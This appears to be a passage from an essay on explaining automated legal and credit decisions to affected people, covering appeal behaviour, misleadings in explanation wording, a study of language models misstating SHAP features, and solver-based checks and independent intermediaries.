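|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works), 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

These shifts are fairly large, although people may act differently after a real ruling than they intend to in an imagined case. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to people feeling respected.

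The experiment varied the explanation but not whether the ruling was correct, so it can't show whether the explanations helped people choose which rulings to appeal. A general explanation of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the particular result, though it gave much less information about whether that result was correct.

Suppose a court issues 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and 60% of people appeal whether or not their ruling is wrong. If explanations lower this to 45% for everyone, the number of wrong rulings that nobody appeals rises from 40 to 55. If better explanations instead lead 30% of people with correct rulings and 90% of those with wrong ones to appeal, total appeals fall from 600 to 360, and only 10 wrong rulings go unchallenged. Explanations reduce appeals in both cases, but only in the second do more people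 appeal wrong rulings.

Courts may not be measuring this. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review which found that evaluations of AI in the justice system measure its efficiency, but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. Both courts in the example would have improved on a measure of efficiency.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. A hearing and a more interpretable decision narrowed the gap. Much of the gap seemed to come from people's beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge was. An explanation can change those beliefs without making the judge more accurate.

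Appeals also have value beyond correcting errors. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* discusses theories in which letting people contest a decision respects their dignity. Under these theories, a court fails to respect people's dignity if it dissuades them from appealing by giving a reassuring but uninformative explanation, even if its ruling was right.

An explanation can still give people good reason to accept a decision. If a refused applicant knows that the default on their record is theirs, learns from the explanation that it was enough for the refusal, and has good evidence that the lender's rule is accurate and lawful, accepting the refusal may save them a hopeless complaint. The same explanation would give an applicant whose record was false a reason to challenge the refusal.

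### Three misreadings of the credit decision

Suppose the lender writes, "Your past default was enough for us to refuse you." The applicant may take the sufficient reason for the only reason, spend money on clearing the record, and then get refused again. A safer version is:

> We refuse everyone with a past default, whatever their income and whether or not they have a guarantor. We would have refused you even without the default, because you have neither enough income nor a guarantor.

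This loses little precision in the credit example, because the proof covers every case. For a neural network, the proof may cover only small changes in income. The lender would then have to say so instead of writing "whatever their income".

An attribution of −20.8 percentage points for the default invites a different mistake. The applicant may think that the default caused a loss of 20.8 points, and that clearing it would raise their chance of approval by the same amount. In fact, clearing it alone would leave them refused. The lender could write:

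> Compared with the average applicant, your past default counted most against you. This does not mean that clearing it would get you a loan.

The new wording drops the numbers and does not say which population "average" refers to. If most people in that population have sufficient income, the applicant's low income can count almost as much as the default, but the applicant would not learn this from the new wording.

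Applicants may also mistake a counterfactual for a promise, although the lender may have retrained its model by the time they reapply. A more careful letter would read:

> When we assessed your application, our system would have approved it if you had had a clean record and a guarantor. We may change the system, so we cannot promise you a loan if you apply again.

This version leaves out the alternative of a clean record and sufficient income. A reader may also assume that the facts it mentions are the most important. Most participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues failed to recognise that a counterfactual does not show which facts matter most.

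Each warning makes the letter longer, and the law requires explanations to be concise, so a lender can't warn against every possible misreading. It could test drafts on people like its applicants and add warnings only for the common misreadings.

### Language models as translators

Companies can also have a language model turn technical results into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, employment and education. Each received a person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP scores, and wrote an explanation for that person. The table shows how often the models got the facts right, in percent.

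| Language model | Feature's value | For or against the person | For or against, credit data only | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 60.5 | 72.5 |

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But even 98% accuracy on the credit data means about six errors in 100 letters with three features each, so between two and six of those letters contained a false statement about what helped or hurt the applicant.

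Applicants would find it hard to spot these errors. In 86% of the cases where a language model got the direction wrong, it presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, as did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described either one correctly when it was among the top features. The false version sounds more sensible than the true one, so an applicant who relies on common sense will accept it and might then try to change something that was helping them.

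The errors also affected some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this amount of experience, so the model got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding people's sex from the language model would not solve this, because the errors came from the other facts about them. The two most accurate models showed no such differences between groups.

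Accurate letters can still be unequal in other ways. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of law school applicants, it often added a sentence assuring non-white applicants that race had played no part in the decision. Because the letters were limited to 250 words, this left less room for the explanation. In letters to non-white applicants, the model mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when it was given their race, and 28.0% when it was not.

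### Checking the rewritten text

*How good is my story?* (2024) describes a way to check such letters automatically. A separate language model extracts the letter's claims about each feature, and a program compares them with the original SHAP table. Van den Bulck and colleagues used this method, checked 100 of the extractions by hand, and found that 94 were completely correct. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a correction step, in which the system sends any mismatches back to the writing model with instructions for fixing them.

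These checks compare the letter with the SHAP scores, so a letter can pass and still mislead people in the same ways that SHAP scores can. The format may also make it easier to mistake an attribution for a cause, because according to Van den Bulck and colleagues, these narratives are supposed to connect the features and the decision in a story of cause and effect.

For proved explanations, a lender could use a stricter check. Suppose a language model receives the proved statement "if N=0, the model refuses, whatever I and G are" and writes, "We refused you because of your past default. Once it is cleared, we can approve you." A program would translate this into two claims about the lender's model and send both to a solver:

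- If N=0, the model refuses. This is true.
- If N=1, I=0 and G=0, the model approves. This is false, so the program rejects the letter.

The solver can't detect an omission. A letter that mentioned only the default would pass, so the program also needs a list of statements that every letter must include. The translation back into logic can also introduce errors. If it turned "we usually refuse people with a past default" into "we always refuse them", the solver would approve the first sentence after checking only the second.

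The lender may not need a language model to explain a short sufficient reason. The lender could write the sentence "We refuse everyone with ..." once, have people test it, and let a simple program fill in the facts. A language model would be more useful for answering an applicant's follow-up questions, which nobody can write out in advance, but the lender would then have to check every answer before sending it.

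### Having someone else examine the proof

Applicants do not need to follow a proof to benefit from it. Merry and colleagues separate an explanation into a claim and the evidence for it. In their medical example, a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing a racing heart, while a pharmacologist examines the clinical trials. Similarly, an applicant could read that the lender refuses everyone with a past default, while a trained intermediary checks the proof. By this standard, a SHAP score alone is not an explanation, because it can only serve as evidence for a claim about how the model behaves.

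The intermediary could work for a regulator or a consumer organisation, and would need access to the model or to a cryptographic proof about it. This intermediary could often do the work once for many people, whereas the case workers that Huang and Grote propose help one person at a time. For example, one verified statement about past defaults could serve thousands of refused applicants, but SHAP scores would have to be recalculated for each combination of facts.

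Applicants would have to trust the intermediary instead of the lender, which helps only if the intermediary is independent and competent. A lender that pays for the examination could choose someone who rarely finds problems. Competence is also hard to ensure, since people who knew formal methods well in the capture-the-flag experiment were confident even when they were wrong. An intermediary should therefore run a proof checker instead of judging formulas by eye, and should search for counterexamples to counteract the tendency to answer "valid".

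The report to the applicant should state the claim in a form that people can test against their own experience. For example, if the intermediary writes "Since March, the lender has refused everyone with a past default," anyone who got a loan from that lender in April despite a default on their record could show that the claim is wrong. People have no such way to check a statement like "The lender's model is fair and well designed."
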